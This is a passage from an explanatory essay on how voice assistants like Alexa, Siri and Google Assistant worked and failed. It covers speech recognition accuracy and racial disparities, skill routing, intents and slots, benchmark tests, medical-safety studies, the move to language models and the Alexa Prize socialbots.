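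Other researchers soon questioned the human error rate used in the comparison. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), IBM's reply, reports a study in which transcribers listened more times and could hear each remark in the context of the conversation. The best of them made far fewer errors on CallHome than Microsoft's transcribers had. IBM called parity on those calls "a distant dream". In August 2017, Microsoft's system matched the human error rate IBM had measured on Switchboard.

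| Word error rate | Switchboard (strangers) | CallHome (friends and family) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, 2016 | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's recognizer, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, 2017 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Microsoft's recognizer, 2017 | 5.1% | not given |

Part of the improvement came from a language model that used the whole conversation so far to predict the next word. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) concluded that human accuracy varies with effort. Earlier measurements on different calls had put the human error rate at 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful work and 9.6% for quick work. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), a follow-up by the Microsoft group, examines the kinds of mistakes people and machines made. According to Xiong and colleagues'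 summary, the same short words caused most errors in both sets of transcripts, and readers found it hard to tell which transcripts a machine had made.

By 2017 a research system working from finished recordings could transcribe telephone calls between strangers about as well as a careful professional. But Microsoft listed noisy rooms, distant microphones and accented speech among the problems still to solve, and an Echo on a kitchen counter could face all of them at once. The company also called moving from recognizing speech to understanding it "the next major frontier".

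### Whose speech the recognizers got wrong

An average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested speech-to-text services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched recordings from the two groups by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left almost 20 hours of speech. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

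All five services made more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with word error rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest average error rate, 41%. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the recordings of Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% for white speakers. Even for white speakers, the error rate of Microsoft's service was about three times that of its research system on Switchboard, although the recordings differed too much for a strict comparison.

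Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. The services' vocabularies covered 98% to 99% of the words each group used, so missing words could not explain much. The companies' language models were secret, but three public ones predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better than the white speakers'. When Black and white speakers said identical phrases, the gap was just as large. That points to the acoustic models. Koenecke and colleagues recommended training on more varied speech, including African American Vernacular English. They tested the services on interviews rather than short commands, so an assistant's error rates in ordinary use may have been lower for everyone.

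These results suggest that the assistants' local generalization to new voices was uneven and depended on whose voices the developers had collected.

Later recognizers made fewer errors overall, but the gap remained. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) tested nine newer models on a varied collection of American speech. The best had an error rate of 4.73%, but all nine had their highest error rate on Black speakers. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, many of them by people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard accents and the accent with the most errors narrowed significantly in only two of the eight sets. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) also concludes that larger models and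 more data have not closed the gap.

### Choosing among thousands of Alexa skills

Once the recognizer had produced "ask for my horoscope for tuesday", the system had to decide which program should handle it. This had been fairly easy when an assistant had 10 or 20 built-in domains, such as calendar and local search, which specialists had designed not to overlap. By 2018 Alexa had more than 40,000 skills by independent developers, and over 50 of them could handle a request for a recipe.

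Amazon's first solution was to make users name the program. A person could say "Open Twitter" and then give a command, or combine the two in a pattern such as "Ask Uber to get me a ride". The combined form worked only for Alexa skills that the user had already enabled. *Efficient Large-Scale Neural Domain Classification with Personalized Attention* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports that people tended to forget both the names and the patterns. The horoscope request has this defect, because it starts with "ask" but doesn't name a program.

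Kim and colleagues, who worked on Alexa at Amazon, built a router that could choose a skill without the user naming it. They had no labeled examples of requests without names, so they made some from requests in which users had named the skill. From "Ask Uber to get me a car", they kept "get me a car" as the example and recorded Uber as the right answer. They threw out fragments that would mean little by themselves, such as "Boston" from "Ask Accuweather for Boston". This gave them 5.34 million examples from 637,975 users, covering 1,500 Alexa skills, without hand labeling.

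The router was a neural network that turned the letters and words of a request into a list of numbers. For each Alexa skill, a small network used those numbers to estimate the probability that the request was meant for that skill. The full version also used the list of skills the user had enabled and gave more weight to the ones that seemed relevant.

The router's first choice was right for 80% of requests without the list of programs the user had enabled, and for 95% with it. Kim and colleagues worried that sentences built from a fixed pattern might be easier than natural ones, so they asked 300 people to rephrase about 12,000 of the test requests in their own words. On these, accuracy was 76% without the list and 90% with it. A good part of the router's success therefore came from knowing what the user had enabled. Someone who asked for a horoscope would probably reach the right program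 if they had enabled only one, but would have had worse odds if they had enabled none.

Choosing the wrong program did not always matter. In a separate trial, judges found 95.5% of the responses to 983 requests acceptable, perhaps because one recipe program can often do the job of another.

### Intents and slots

The chosen program then had to turn the text into an intent and slots that a computer could act on. An intent is the action the user wants, chosen from a list written in advance, and a slot is a blank in the intent that a word or phrase from the request fills. Kumar and colleagues compare an intent to a function in ordinary programming, which does the work, and slots to the function's parameters, which supply the details.

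Developers wrote the lists themselves with a set of tools called the Alexa Skills Kit. The example in *Just ASK* happens to be a horoscope program. Its one intent, GetHoroscope, has a slot called Sign, which takes one of the signs of the zodiac, and a slot called Date, for which Amazon supplied a ready-made type. The developer also wrote sample phrases, with the slots in braces:

- what is the horoscope for {Sign}
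- what will the horoscope for {Sign} be on {Date}
- get me my horoscope

A deterministic matcher, which always gives the same result for the same words, converted these samples into a network of permitted paths. "What will the horoscope for Leo be on Tuesday" follows one of the paths from beginning to end, so the matcher was guaranteed to accept it. To handle variations that follow none of these three paths, such as "My horoscope for Tuesday," Amazon trained a statistical model on the same samples.

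The statistical model that ran Alexa skills until 2020 was simple. According to Amazon, it scored each intent by adding up weights, mainly for single words and short runs of words. "Horoscope for" occurs in the samples for GetHoroscope, so it would raise that intent's score. The model then selected the intent with the highest score.

To fill the slots, the model gave every word a tag:

| my | horoscope | for | Tuesday |
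|---|---|---|---|
| Other | Other | Other | Date |

A slot can span several words. Rao and colleagues give the example "set an alarm for six a.m.", in which "alarm" is tagged NotificationType and "six" and "a.m." are both tagged Time. The model assigned the tags together instead of one at a time, because the tag of one word affects which tags are likely for its neighbors.

The same word could need different tags in different phrases. *Multi-Task Networks With Universe, Group, and Task Feature Learning* (Pentyala, Liu and Dreyer, 2019) lists four tags for "one" in the training phrases of various Alexa skills. The word was part of a name in "tune to the bbc one station", a channel in "change to channel one", a number in "score sixty one" and an answer in "four one", presumably in a quiz. Each developer had invented a separate set of tags, so what the model learned about "one" from a television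 skill could mislead it in a quiz skill.

Pentyala and colleagues also measured how well newer neural models did with real requests to 90 of the busiest Alexa skills. On average, the models chose the right intent about 94% of the time and scored about 81 out of 100 for slots, on a scale that penalizes both missed and wrong slots. But for film and television programs, most of the models chose the right intent less than 70% of the time.

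### The call and the reply

The horoscope request now consisted of the intent GetHoroscope, a date and an empty slot for the star sign. A developer could mark a slot as required, and Alexa would then ask for it with a prepared question, such as "What is your sign?" Kumar and colleagues provided a few such routines, including one that confirmed a doubtful answer by asking, for example, whether the user meant Portland, Oregon. They acknowledged that this was a limited form of dialogue.

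After the user answered "Leo", Alexa sent the intent and the completed slots over the internet to a web service, a program the developer ran on a separate computer. In the simplest case, that program looked up Tuesday's text for Leo and sent it back. Alexa's speech synthesizer turned the text into sound, and the Echo played it. The program could also return a recording, or a picture for devices with screens.

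Alexa itself only filled in a form, which required no knowledge of astrology or of why a person might want a horoscope. The statistical model would have learned to select the intent from the same sample phrases just as well if the developer had named it Function7.

Once the horoscope program opened, the user could not reach any of Alexa's built-in abilities until the program finished or the user stopped responding to it. Kumar and colleagues imposed this limit to keep a badly made Alexa skill from interfering with Amazon's own features, though they knew it made conversation less natural. The limit also made it hard for one request to use two programs. For example, neither the horoscope program nor the calendar could by itself carry out the request "read me my horoscope, and if it's bad, cancel my dentist."

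### How errors add up

A request succeeded only if every stage worked correctly. If speech recognition, intent classification and slot filling were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right for 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of requests. Adding a router with the same accuracy would lower this to about 81%. Real errors are not fully independent, and if every stage failed on the same mumbled requests, the success rate could be as high as 95%.

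Slots make the problem worse, because one request may have several of them and an error in any one can spoil the result. *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling* (Chen, Zhuo and Wang, 2019) lists the scores of earlier systems on Snips, a public benchmark made from requests to a voice assistant. The best of them chose the right intent 97% of the time and scored 88.8 for slots, but it got the intent and every slot right in only 75.5% of requests. It was also given correct text, so these figures don't include speech recognition errors.

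The system failed on a request that began "need to see mother joan of the angels", which asked for showings of a Polish film. It mistook the title for another kind of object and chose the intent for booking a restaurant. Chen and colleagues replaced the system with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on books and Wikipedia, and adapted it to the task. BERT got this request right, possibly because Wikipedia mentions the film, and raised the share of requests handled without any error to 92.8%.

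To measure how speech recognition errors affected language understanding, Rao and colleagues ran a language-understanding model on the recognizer's transcripts of requests to Alexa, and then on correct transcripts. With correct transcripts, the rate of wrong intents, or mistakes about what the user wanted, fell by 56%, and the combined rate of intent and slot errors fell by 41%.

Some of this loss occurred when one stage passed its result to the next. The recognizer compared many candidates but passed on only the top-ranked one, so the later stages had no information that "fifteen" had scored almost as high as "fifty". Rao and colleagues trained the stages together. In their system, using the right answer to pick the best of four candidate results would have cut wrong intents to 38% of the original rate. A good answer was therefore often among the candidates, but the system had no reliable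 way to pick it. Without access to the right answer, the jointly trained system reduced the combined error rate by only about 3%.

### Requests that nobody had listed

Better accuracy at every stage would have fixed the wrong timers and the missed film title, but it would not have widened the range of things an assistant could do. Suppose a user asks, "Is my horoscope for Tuesday better than the one for Monday?" A person could read both horoscopes and give an opinion. Even if the recognizer gets every word right, the horoscope program has only one intent, GetHoroscope, which fetches a horoscope, and nothing that compares two of them. The words "horoscope" and "Tuesday" would probably steer the request to that intent, and the user would hear a single horoscope.

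The developer could fix this by adding an intent called CompareHoroscopes, with its own sample phrases and code. The assistant could then answer that question, but still not which of the twelve signs had the best week. The statistical model generalized from the sample phrases to other ways of making the same request, but a programmer had to add each new kind of request.

Engineers could at least design the system to detect requests that were not on its list. Rao and colleagues gave one of their models 42 known intents and a category called "other", so that it could reject requests outside those intents. Alexa could also respond to an unfamiliar request by suggesting a skill that might handle it. That helped only if a developer had anticipated the request, and the suggested skill was also limited to its own list of requests.

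Assistants used machine learning mainly to match a sentence to one of the actions that people had written in advance. This matching was the switch in Adams and colleagues' "big switch statement".

### Why engineers chose this design

Kumar and colleagues accept that neural networks trained from end to end, which learn the whole task from examples without separate stages, often perform better. They decided against such networks mainly because changing one part of the system can affect all the others, and Amazon wanted to improve each part independently.

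Amazon also needed a system that non-specialists could use. Its own teams were asking for voice features faster than its language specialists could build them, and most outside developers knew nothing about speech recognition. These developers wanted predictable results. If a developer had written "get me my horoscope" as a sample phrase, the matcher would accept it every time, while a purely statistical model might not.

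Data was also scarce. A new Alexa skill had no recorded user requests to learn from, and Amazon (2018) reported that developers typically supplied only a few hundred sample phrases. Simple models can learn something from so few, and Amazon could also reuse what it had learned in other domains, since phrases like "tell me about" and the names of cities appear in many of them. Its researchers first trained a network on millions of labeled requests from established domains such as music and weather, then adjusted it to each new skill. This cut errors by an average of 14% across 200 Alexa skills. Learning did transfer, but only modestly, and between similar kinds of short spoken commands.

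Amazon wanted a new model to be ready in minutes rather than hours, because developers had to find problems by trying out their programs. Kumar and colleagues admit that this need for speed conflicted with the demand for accuracy. The routers had to be quick too, and Kim and colleagues' version handled 99% of requests within 15 milliseconds.

Finally, because Amazon passed requests to developers in a fixed form, as intents and slots, it could switch to a better model without asking anyone to rewrite an Alexa skill. It began to do so in 2020. The simple models had treated "buy me an apple" and "order an orange for me" as having almost nothing in common, whereas the new neural networks represented words with similar meanings by similar numbers. Amazon expected the networks to raise accuracy by an average of 15% in the Alexa skills that used them. They made Alexa better at recognizing an order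 for fruit, but a developer still had to write the code that placed the order.

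## What assistants did well and badly in use

In July 2018, two firms published tests of the same voice assistants. Siri answered 79% of the questions correctly in one test and gave adequate answers to 11% in the other. Both figures can be right, because the firms asked very different questions.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The higher figure comes from the *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test* by Loup Ventures, a venture capital firm. Loup asked each assistant the same 800 questions and recorded whether it understood each one and whether it responded correctly. The questions covered general information ("Who do the Twins play tonight?"), local businesses, navigation, shopping ("Can you order me more paper towels?") and commands, such as setting a reminder to call somebody at 2 p.m.

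The lower figure comes from Cognilytica, an AI research and advisory firm that wanted to measure knowledge and reasoning rather than speech recognition. TechTarget's *Full benefits of voice assistant tech yet to be realized* describes its benchmark as 120 questions in 12 categories, although the 2019 percentages would fit 144 questions better. One question was "Should I put a wool sweater in the dryer?" Another required the assistant to work out who "he" was when Paul tried to call George on the phone "but he wasn't successful".

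Both firms repeated their tests. The table shows Cognilytica's results beside Loup's, with the more exact figures from *Google Assistant Wins Another Open Question Test* and ETCentric's *Google Assistant Wins Top Spot in Loup Ventures IQ Test* (2019).

| Test | Google Assistant | Siri | Alexa | Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loup, July 2018 (phones) | 85.5% | 78.5% | 61.4% | 52.4% |
| Loup, December 2018 (speakers) | 87.9% | 74.6% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
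| Loup, August 2019 (phones) | 92.9% | 83.1% | 79.8% | not tested |
| Cognilytica, July 2018 | 23% | 11% | 25% | 12% |
| Cognilytica, 2019 | 34.0% | 24.3% | 34.7% | 31.9% |

To answer the question about the Twins, an assistant needs a sports schedule and a way to recognize questions about it. Once developers have supplied both, it can answer the same question about any team. Developers had not supplied a list of which appliances ruin which garments. A person can answer the question about the sweater by knowing that heat can shrink wool and that the owner wants the sweater to keep its size. In the sentence about Paul, "he" could grammatically refer to either man, so the listener has to know that the caller is the one who fails when nobody answers.

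A score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Suppose an assistant correctly handles 90% of the questions its developers prepared for and 10% of all others. It will score 86% on a test where 95% of the questions are ones they prepared for, but 26% on a test where only 20% are.

Loup Ventures' mix of questions favored the assistants because the firm changed some questions before each round to reflect what assistants had become able to do. The test was therefore a reasonable guide to how well they did their intended job, but a poor measure of progress toward anything broader. Even as scores approached 100%, the firm itself cautioned in 2019 that the assistants "are not generally intelligent".

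Other firms were less impressed. In the test described in Forrester's *Voice Assistants Cannot Answer All Your Questions*, the four main assistants answered only 35% of 180 commercial questions, such as which waterproof mascara is best. Perficient's *Rating the Smarts of the Digital Personal Assistants in 2019* (2019) covers 4,999 factual questions and counts an answer as correct only if it is complete and direct, so a date of birth did not count as an answer to "How old is Abraham Lincoln?" Every assistant that Perficient had also tested in 2018 was less accurate in 2019, while scores in Loup's tests rose over the same period. Perficient suspected that the existing algorithms had reached their limits and that the next big improvement would need a new approach.

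### Why easy questions went wrong

Speech recognition caused few of the errors in Loup's tests. In 2019 Google Assistant understood all 800 questions, Alexa misunderstood one and Siri misunderstood two. Alexa still got about 160 wrong. In the 2018 rounds, nearly every misunderstanding involved a proper name, often of a town or restaurant.

Assistants made some errors by choosing a prepared action that was close to the right one. In Loup Ventures' *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test* of December 2018, testers asked how much a manicure would cost. Google Assistant gave typical salon prices, while Alexa offered to sell a $59 manicure kit. Alexa presumably ran a product search because the question contained a word about price and the name of something Amazon sold. In Perficient's test, Cortana made a similar error when asked about sales tax in California, returning general information about the state.

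Other errors depended more on what each company owned than on how good its software was. Siri did best on commands in 2019, with 93% to Google Assistant's 86%, because Apple had connected it to the iPhone's calls, messages and calendar. Alexa ran on the iPhone as an ordinary app and could not send a text message. Google Assistant did best on information questions, with 96% to Alexa's 93% and Siri's 76%. It could read out the short answers that Google's search engine already displayed above the results, while other assistants often gave a list of links.

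Companies could raise their scores quickly by filling such gaps. Siri's score on Apple's HomePod speaker rose from 52% to 75% between February and December 2018, which Loup attributed to Apple enabling new kinds of request. The improvement was useful to HomePod owners, but it came from lengthening the list of things Siri could do.

### What people asked for at home

In practice, people mostly asked voice assistants to do things they were designed to do. A 2019 paper by Tawfiq Ammari and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo covers 193,665 commands from 82 Alexa users and 65,499 from 88 Google Home users, taken from the logs that Amazon and Google kept between May 2015 and August 2017. On both devices, the three largest categories were music, spoken searches and controlling other devices. Device control made up about 17% of the Alexa commands and 10% of the Google Home commands, and usually meant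 switching lights on or off.

These logs also contain failures that a prepared list of questions would miss. About 11% of the Alexa entries and 17% of the Google Home entries were requests the device had not understood or conversation it had mistaken for a command. Amazon and Google log errors differently, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but both are far above the rates in Loup's tests, where Siri and Alexa never misunderstood more than 2% of the questions. The logs are older, and Loup's testers put their questions deliberately, while a home speaker also picks up family conversation.

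In *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) analyzed 38,465 commands logged from 18 families' Google Home speakers between May 2017 and April 2019. Most of the adults used the speakers mainly to play music and control devices. Children played games and music, asked factual questions and made small talk.

These logs follow the same people over time, so unlike NPR's survey of speaker owners, they can show whether individuals widened their use with experience. On the whole, people did not. Almost everyone kept trying new commands, but these rarely became habits for adults, though they more often did for children. One 13-year-old used the speaker mainly for games in the first year, then moved on to alarms, weather, music and device control. Garg and Sengupta cite an earlier log study by Bentley and colleagues (2018), which found that a household's pattern of use settled after the first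 few days.

Users did much of the adapting. When a ten-year-old asked for Justin Bieber, Google Home recognized the name as "Juxter" and started a radio mix for that name. The boy's father repeated the request with exaggerated vowels, and the boy copied him. Most children needed this help only in the first two or three months. By then they had learned to shorten their sentences or speak up. In four families, though, the children kept correcting misunderstandings throughout, in an average of 80% of their commands.

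Owners were generally content. Reuters Institute's *The Future of Voice and the Implications for News*, published in 2018, reports that 69% of users would replace or upgrade their speaker when necessary, although most used it only for basic commands such as music, weather and timers. Many did not know what else it could do, and poor speech recognition discouraged wider use. Owners could be satisfied with an assistant that scored 25% on Cognilytica's questions because few had bought a speaker to answer questions of that kind.

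### Medical questions

Users could not be relied on to spot an assistant's medical errors, although they may spot nearly all its errors about trivia, as Perficient judged they would in its test. *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) studied 54 adults as they tried to solve medical problems with Siri on an iPad, Alexa on an Echo Dot and Google Assistant on a Home Mini. The sessions took place in a laboratory at Northeastern University in Boston between December 2017 and February 2018. With each assistant, participants attempted two tasks about medication and one about an emergency. They used their own words and had five minutes for each task.

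In one medication task, the participant had a nut allergy and asthma, was taking a blood thinner, and wanted to know what to take for a headache. At the end of each task, participants said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist then rated the worst harm that each potentially harmful action could cause.

Bickmore and colleagues obtained complete data for 394 tasks. In 226 of them (57%), the participant gave up or ran out of time without deciding on an action. Of the 168 actions that participants reported, 49 could have caused harm, and 27 of those could have caused death.

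| Assistant | Tasks | No action reported | Potentially harmful actions | Potentially fatal actions | Harmful share of reported actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 (92%) | 2 | 2 | 18% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 (56%) | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Siri | 129 | 29 (22%) | 27 | 18 | 27% |

Alexa caused the least potential harm because it almost never gave people anything to act on, even with popular medical add-ons from WebMD and the Mayo Clinic installed. Siri displayed web pages, so most participants found some answer. Participants also trusted Siri most, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for Google Assistant and 1 for Alexa. When people reached a decision, it was more often harmful with Google Assistant than with Siri.

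One participant told Siri they were taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. and named it after the back pain. The participant took this to mean that drinking was fine until ten o'clock, although combining opioids with alcohol can stop breathing.

Bickmore and colleagues analyzed 44 of the harmful cases and held the assistant solely responsible for 13, the user solely responsible for 20, and both responsible for 11. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the user left out part of the problem and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. But in 24 cases, the user had started with a complete and correct question.

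These figures do not estimate how often assistants harmed people in ordinary life, because the sample was small, the raters assumed the worst, and Bickmore and colleagues admit that they wrote problems beyond the assistants' abilities. But the study may have understated the assistants' failures in one respect. It included only native speakers of English, because a pilot had shown that the assistants misrecognized other speakers extremely often. Participants with experience of assistants did not do significantly better than others, so practice with timers and music apparently did not prepare them for harder questions.

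### Four kinds of failure

Apart from speech recognition errors, most failures in these studies came from missing knowledge, lost context, difficulty with multi-part requests, or a lack of common sense. Some had several of these causes.

Missing knowledge was the easiest failure to repair. The HomePod answered many questions by saying it couldn't get the answer on that device, and Apple could fix this by connecting the HomePod to another source of information. Amazon did much the same for Alexa, which by December 2018 could quote stock prices without an add-on.

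Bickmore and colleagues found that the assistants had minimal ability to use context beyond the current sentence, although many participants assumed they could follow a conversation. One emergency task described an elderly man who clutches his chest and falls down. A participant told Siri all of this, but Siri misrecognized several words and returned a useless web search. The participant then asked only what to do "if a guy falls down". A person who had heard the first question would have remembered that the man clutched his chest, but Siri returned pages about falls. The participant decided to keep the man still and look for bleeding, although the man probably needed an ambulance for a heart attack.

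Assistants could also fail to take their location into account. One man in Ammari's study complained that the speaker in his kitchen wouldn't turn the light off unless he said "kitchen light".

Assistants struggled with requests that had several parts because each request had to lead to a single prepared action. One participant in the medical study needed to know whether ginseng was safe to take with Coumadin, a blood thinner. The participant asked Alexa to define ginseng and then Coumadin, and got correct definitions. Alexa couldn't answer a third question, about ginseng and the US drug regulator, and the participant concluded that the combination was probably safe. Neither definition covered the dangerous interaction between the two substances.

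Users could get around this limit for actions they wanted regularly. By 2018 they could set up a routine, so that "good morning" would turn on the lights, read the weather and start a playlist. But they had to define the combination in advance.

Common sense is the hardest of the four to define. The wool sweater and Paul's phone call are both examples that require everyday knowledge people seldom state because everyone has it. The alarm for back pain is a worse case, because Siri responded as if it had understood. Anyone who knew what an opioid was, or even why a person might ask how many drinks they can have, would have seen that setting an alarm did not answer the question.

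The assistants' failures with context, compound requests and common sense probably share a cause in their design. The software matched one sentence at a time to a listed action, without working out the user's situation. If this is the cause, replacing the matching program with one that can use the whole conversation and broad knowledge of the world should remove most of these failures, even with the same list of actions. The assistants should still be unable to perform actions that aren't on the list.

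### Rebuilding the assistants on language models

Amazon, Google and Apple have since made roughly that change. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, and later that year Google began replacing Google Assistant on its speakers with Gemini for Home. Apple announced an AI-powered Siri in 2024 but did not deliver it, then presented a new version called Siri AI on 8 June 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Apple reintroduces the AI-powered Siri it announced at WWDC 2024*). The new Siri is built on Google's Gemini models.

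All three use a large language model to decide what to do. In outline, such a system works like this:

1. The software gives the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of each function it may use, such as one that fetches a horoscope.
2. The model writes either a reply to the user or an instruction to run one of the functions, with the details filled in.
3. If the model has chosen a function, the software runs it and adds the result to the text in front of the model.
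4. The model then writes another instruction or a final reply.

In the old Alexa, comparing Monday's horoscope with Tuesday's would have needed a separate intent. In the new design, the model can run the same function once for each day and compare the two texts. It can also keep track of the first half of a request while handling the second. Developers still write the functions, but they no longer have to foresee every combination.

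The diagnosis predicts most of the improvements that companies and reviewers describe. Dotson (2026), in *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*, describes an assistant that can hold a conversation, use what is on the screen and draw on the user's email and messages, all of which supply context that the old Siri lacked. In one of Apple's demonstrations, a user asks whether some shoes, a shirt and a few other items will fit into a backpack. Nobody could have written answers in advance for every bag and every pair of shoes. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, lists more natural conversation among the main benefits of Amazon's Alexa+.

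Missing actions have remained a separate problem. However well a language model understands a request to dim the lights, it can dim them only if it has access to a function for doing so. In July 2026 Amazon was still adding actions one group at a time. *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports new tools that let makers of smart home products connect more of their features to Alexa+, and a way to pay for bookings by voice. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) covers the same expansion.

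By late 2026, people could buy or use these products in several countries. Alexa+ had reached web browsers in Britain by 20 July (Wilmot, 2026, *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK*), and in October Amazon introduced a $199.99 bedside clock with Alexa+ (Agarwal, 2026, *Amazon's new Echo Time alarm clock*). Reviewers had Siri AI by early September. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes a reviewer who had used Siri constantly in 2011, lost interest once the novelty wore off and grown bored again after each later update. This time the reviewer preferred Siri AI to Gemini on an Android phone, largely because it required so little thought to use.

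The evidence about the new assistants is weaker than the evidence about the old ones. It is mostly announcements and individual opinions, with nothing comparable to Loup's 800 questions or Bickmore and colleagues' 394 tasks. It supports the diagnosis, but it cannot show how often the new assistants still lose track of a conversation, or whether their medical advice is safer. Their wrong answers, when fluent, could also be harder to spot than the old assistants' errors, such as naming an alarm after someone's back.

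### Timers and lights

Newer assistants appear to have become worse at some of what the old ones did well. *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* ("I tested Alexa+ and switched it off again in annoyance after a week"; mobiFlip, 2026) is by a longtime Alexa user with several Echo devices. It describes the old version as often irritating because of its limited understanding, but useful for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio. It argues that Alexa only ever needed to do such things reliably, and that Amazon spoiled exactly what had worked by making it smarter.

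Voice assistants of the late 2010s were less dependable than people may remember. When Loup tested smart speakers in December 2018, Siri carried out 85% of commands correctly, and Google Assistant, in second place, only 73%. *Studying Breakdowns in Interactions with Smart Speakers* (2019) describes a man whose smart bulbs came on while he was away on vacation. He suspected a software update but couldn't tell whether the bulbs or his Google Home was responsible.

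Still, simple commands could plausibly get worse with a language model. Unlike the old Alexa's exact matcher, a language model writes a new instruction for each request, and it may not write the same one every time. It also takes far more computation than matching a few words, so the light may take longer to come on. That delay is minor for a question about drug interactions but annoying for a light switch, and households ask for the light far more often. A company could combine the two methods by keeping an exact matcher for commands like "set a ten-minute timer" and sending only the requests it doesn't recognize to the language model.

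## Open conversation and the people behind the automation

Before language models could handle requests that developers hadn't anticipated, companies tried other ways to go beyond fixed commands. Amazon held a contest for programs that could chat about almost anything. Google built a telephone caller that sounded human but could handle only a few kinds of calls. Facebook offered an assistant that accepted any request and had people do what its software could not. All three seemed closer to general intelligence than an assistant setting a kitchen timer, but they relied on people to do some of the work, either beforehand or while the user waited.

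### The Alexa Prize

In September 2016 Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a $2.5 million contest for university teams to build a socialbot, a program that chats on open topics. The goal was a coherent and engaging 20-minute conversation about subjects such as sports, politics and technology. *Conversational AI* (Ram, Gabriel and colleagues, 2018), Amazon's account of the first year, explains how the contest differed from Turing's test. Users knew they were talking to a machine, and Amazon wanted them to have a good conversation with it rather than try to expose it.

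Anyone who said "Alexa, let's chat" was connected to one of 15 socialbots at random, without being told which one. Afterwards, Alexa asked users to rate from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that socialbot again. Between May and November 2017, users talked to the socialbots for more than 40,000 hours.

Amazon supplied the speech recognition and the synthetic voice, and the teams built everything in between. Many of them used some version of this design:

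1. The program analyzed the user's words for the topic, any names, the user's mood and the kind of remark, such as a question or an opinion. It also tried to work out what words like "he" and "it" referred to.
2. Specialized modules, for example for news, films, facts or jokes, each proposed a reply.
3. A ranker scored the candidate replies and chose one.

Some modules filled in templates that a person had written. Others looked up a suitable sentence in a large collection, such as comments from the discussion site Reddit, and a few generated new sentences with a neural network.

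Ranking replies was harder than routing requests to Alexa skills. A request for a horoscope has few right answers, but "what do you think of Barack Obama?" has hundreds of reasonable ones. Some teams wrote rules for choosing, while the makers of a socialbot called Alana trained a ranker on users' ratings. The makers of MILABot used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error on a reward signal. Each reply the ranker chose counted as an action, and the rewards came from ratings of whole conversations. The ranker could therefore learn to choose a reply that was less pleasing at that moment but led to a better conversation.

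### Inside the winning socialbot

The 2017 winner, Sounding Board, came from the University of Washington and relied mostly on rules. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (Fang, 2019), a dissertation by the team's student leader, describes a main program that handed control to small programs for particular activities, such as telling a joke or discussing a film. It used a hand-written decision tree to choose the next activity and relied heavily on hand-written text patterns to interpret what the user had said.

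People had also written most of the material Sounding Board discussed. The team collected about 30,000 interesting facts and 24,000 amusing thoughts from Reddit, along with 452 jokes from an Amazon service, and added new headlines every day. Software linked each item to the topics it mentioned, so the conversation could move between items that shared a topic.

Fang illustrates this with a sample conversation assembled from exchanges with real users. A headline about neural networks mentioned self-driving cars, which led to advice about noting a witness's license plate after an accident, and then to a joke about a dog that parks in the barking lot. The three items had only the word "car" in common. Earlier in the sample, a user said their favorite part of a Superman film was when he met "Lewis Leah", probably a speech recognition error for Lois Lane. Sounding Board replied "Interesting" and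 moved on to the film's directors, and Fang acknowledges that it continued as if it had understood.

### Two minutes with users, ten with judges

The socialbots improved during the contest, but the length of a conversation depended greatly on who was talking.

| Socialbots | Who rated them | Average rating (out of 5) | Length of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15, end of the 2017 semifinals | Alexa users | 2.87 | 1 min 35 s (median) |
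| Three finalists, before the 2017 final | Alexa users | 3.45, up from 2.77 | 1 min 53 s (median) |
| Sounding Board, 2017 final | Judges | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s (average) |
| 2018 socialbots | Alexa users | 3.61 | 2 min 18 s (median) |
| Gunrock, 2018 final | Judges | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s (average) |

In the 2017 final, a person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened. Amazon had told the speakers to keep the conversation going until two judges pressed a stop button. Ordinary users could leave whenever they liked, and Fang found that most of the very short conversations began by accident, when Alexa mistook something else for a request to chat. Conversations with Sounding Board averaged 4 minutes 30 seconds, counting only rated conversations in which the user spoke at least three times.

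The table also compares medians with averages, and a few long conversations can raise an average a lot. One in ten live conversations with the 2017 finalists lasted longer than about eight minutes. The judged final therefore measured roughly how long a socialbot could keep a conversation going with a determined partner, while the live median is a better guide to the typical user's experience.

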